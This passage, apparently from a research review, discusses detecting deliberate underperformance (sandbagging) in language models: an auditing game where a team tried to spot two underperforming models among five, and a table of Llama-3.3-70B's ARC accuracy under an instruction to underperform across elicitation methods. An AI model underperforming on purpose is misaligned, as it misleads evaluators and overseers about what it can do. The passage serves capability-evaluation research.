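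Taylor and colleagues also tested whether improvement shows that a model was withholding a capability. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team had to identify those two. Without training the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. It then trained the models on a few correct demonstrations and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the underperforming models' full performance on that task. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement did not show which models had been underperforming. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it.

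### When nothing raises the score

The opposite mistake is to take a failed attempt at elicitation as proof that the model lacks the skill. The second team in the auditing game also made this mistake. It trained one model on several other tasks, saw no improvement on a set of hacking challenges, and classified the model as harmless, although the model had been underperforming on those challenges.

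Llama-3.3-70B's results on ARC show how much depends on the method.

| Method, under the instruction to underperform | Accuracy on ARC |
|---|---|
| None | 6.50% |
| Prefilled answer | 10.75% |
| Five worked examples | 12.58% |
| Prefilled answer and ablation | 21.50% |
| Five worked examples and ablation | 46.92% |
| Trained intervention on the selected heads | 87.40% |

An evaluator who stopped after the fourth row might report that a model with 70 billion parameters can't do grade-school science. Searches over heads can also give false negatives. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their search could miss combinations of heads that help only when removed together, so finding no useful set would not show that none exists.

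A negative result is stronger evidence if the same method has already revealed a skill known to be concealed in a comparable model. Taylor and colleagues found that training models to stop refusing harmful requests did not raise any of their test scores, even for the two models that were underperforming. An evaluator who tried only that method on a new model and saw no gain would learn almost nothing about what the model can do.
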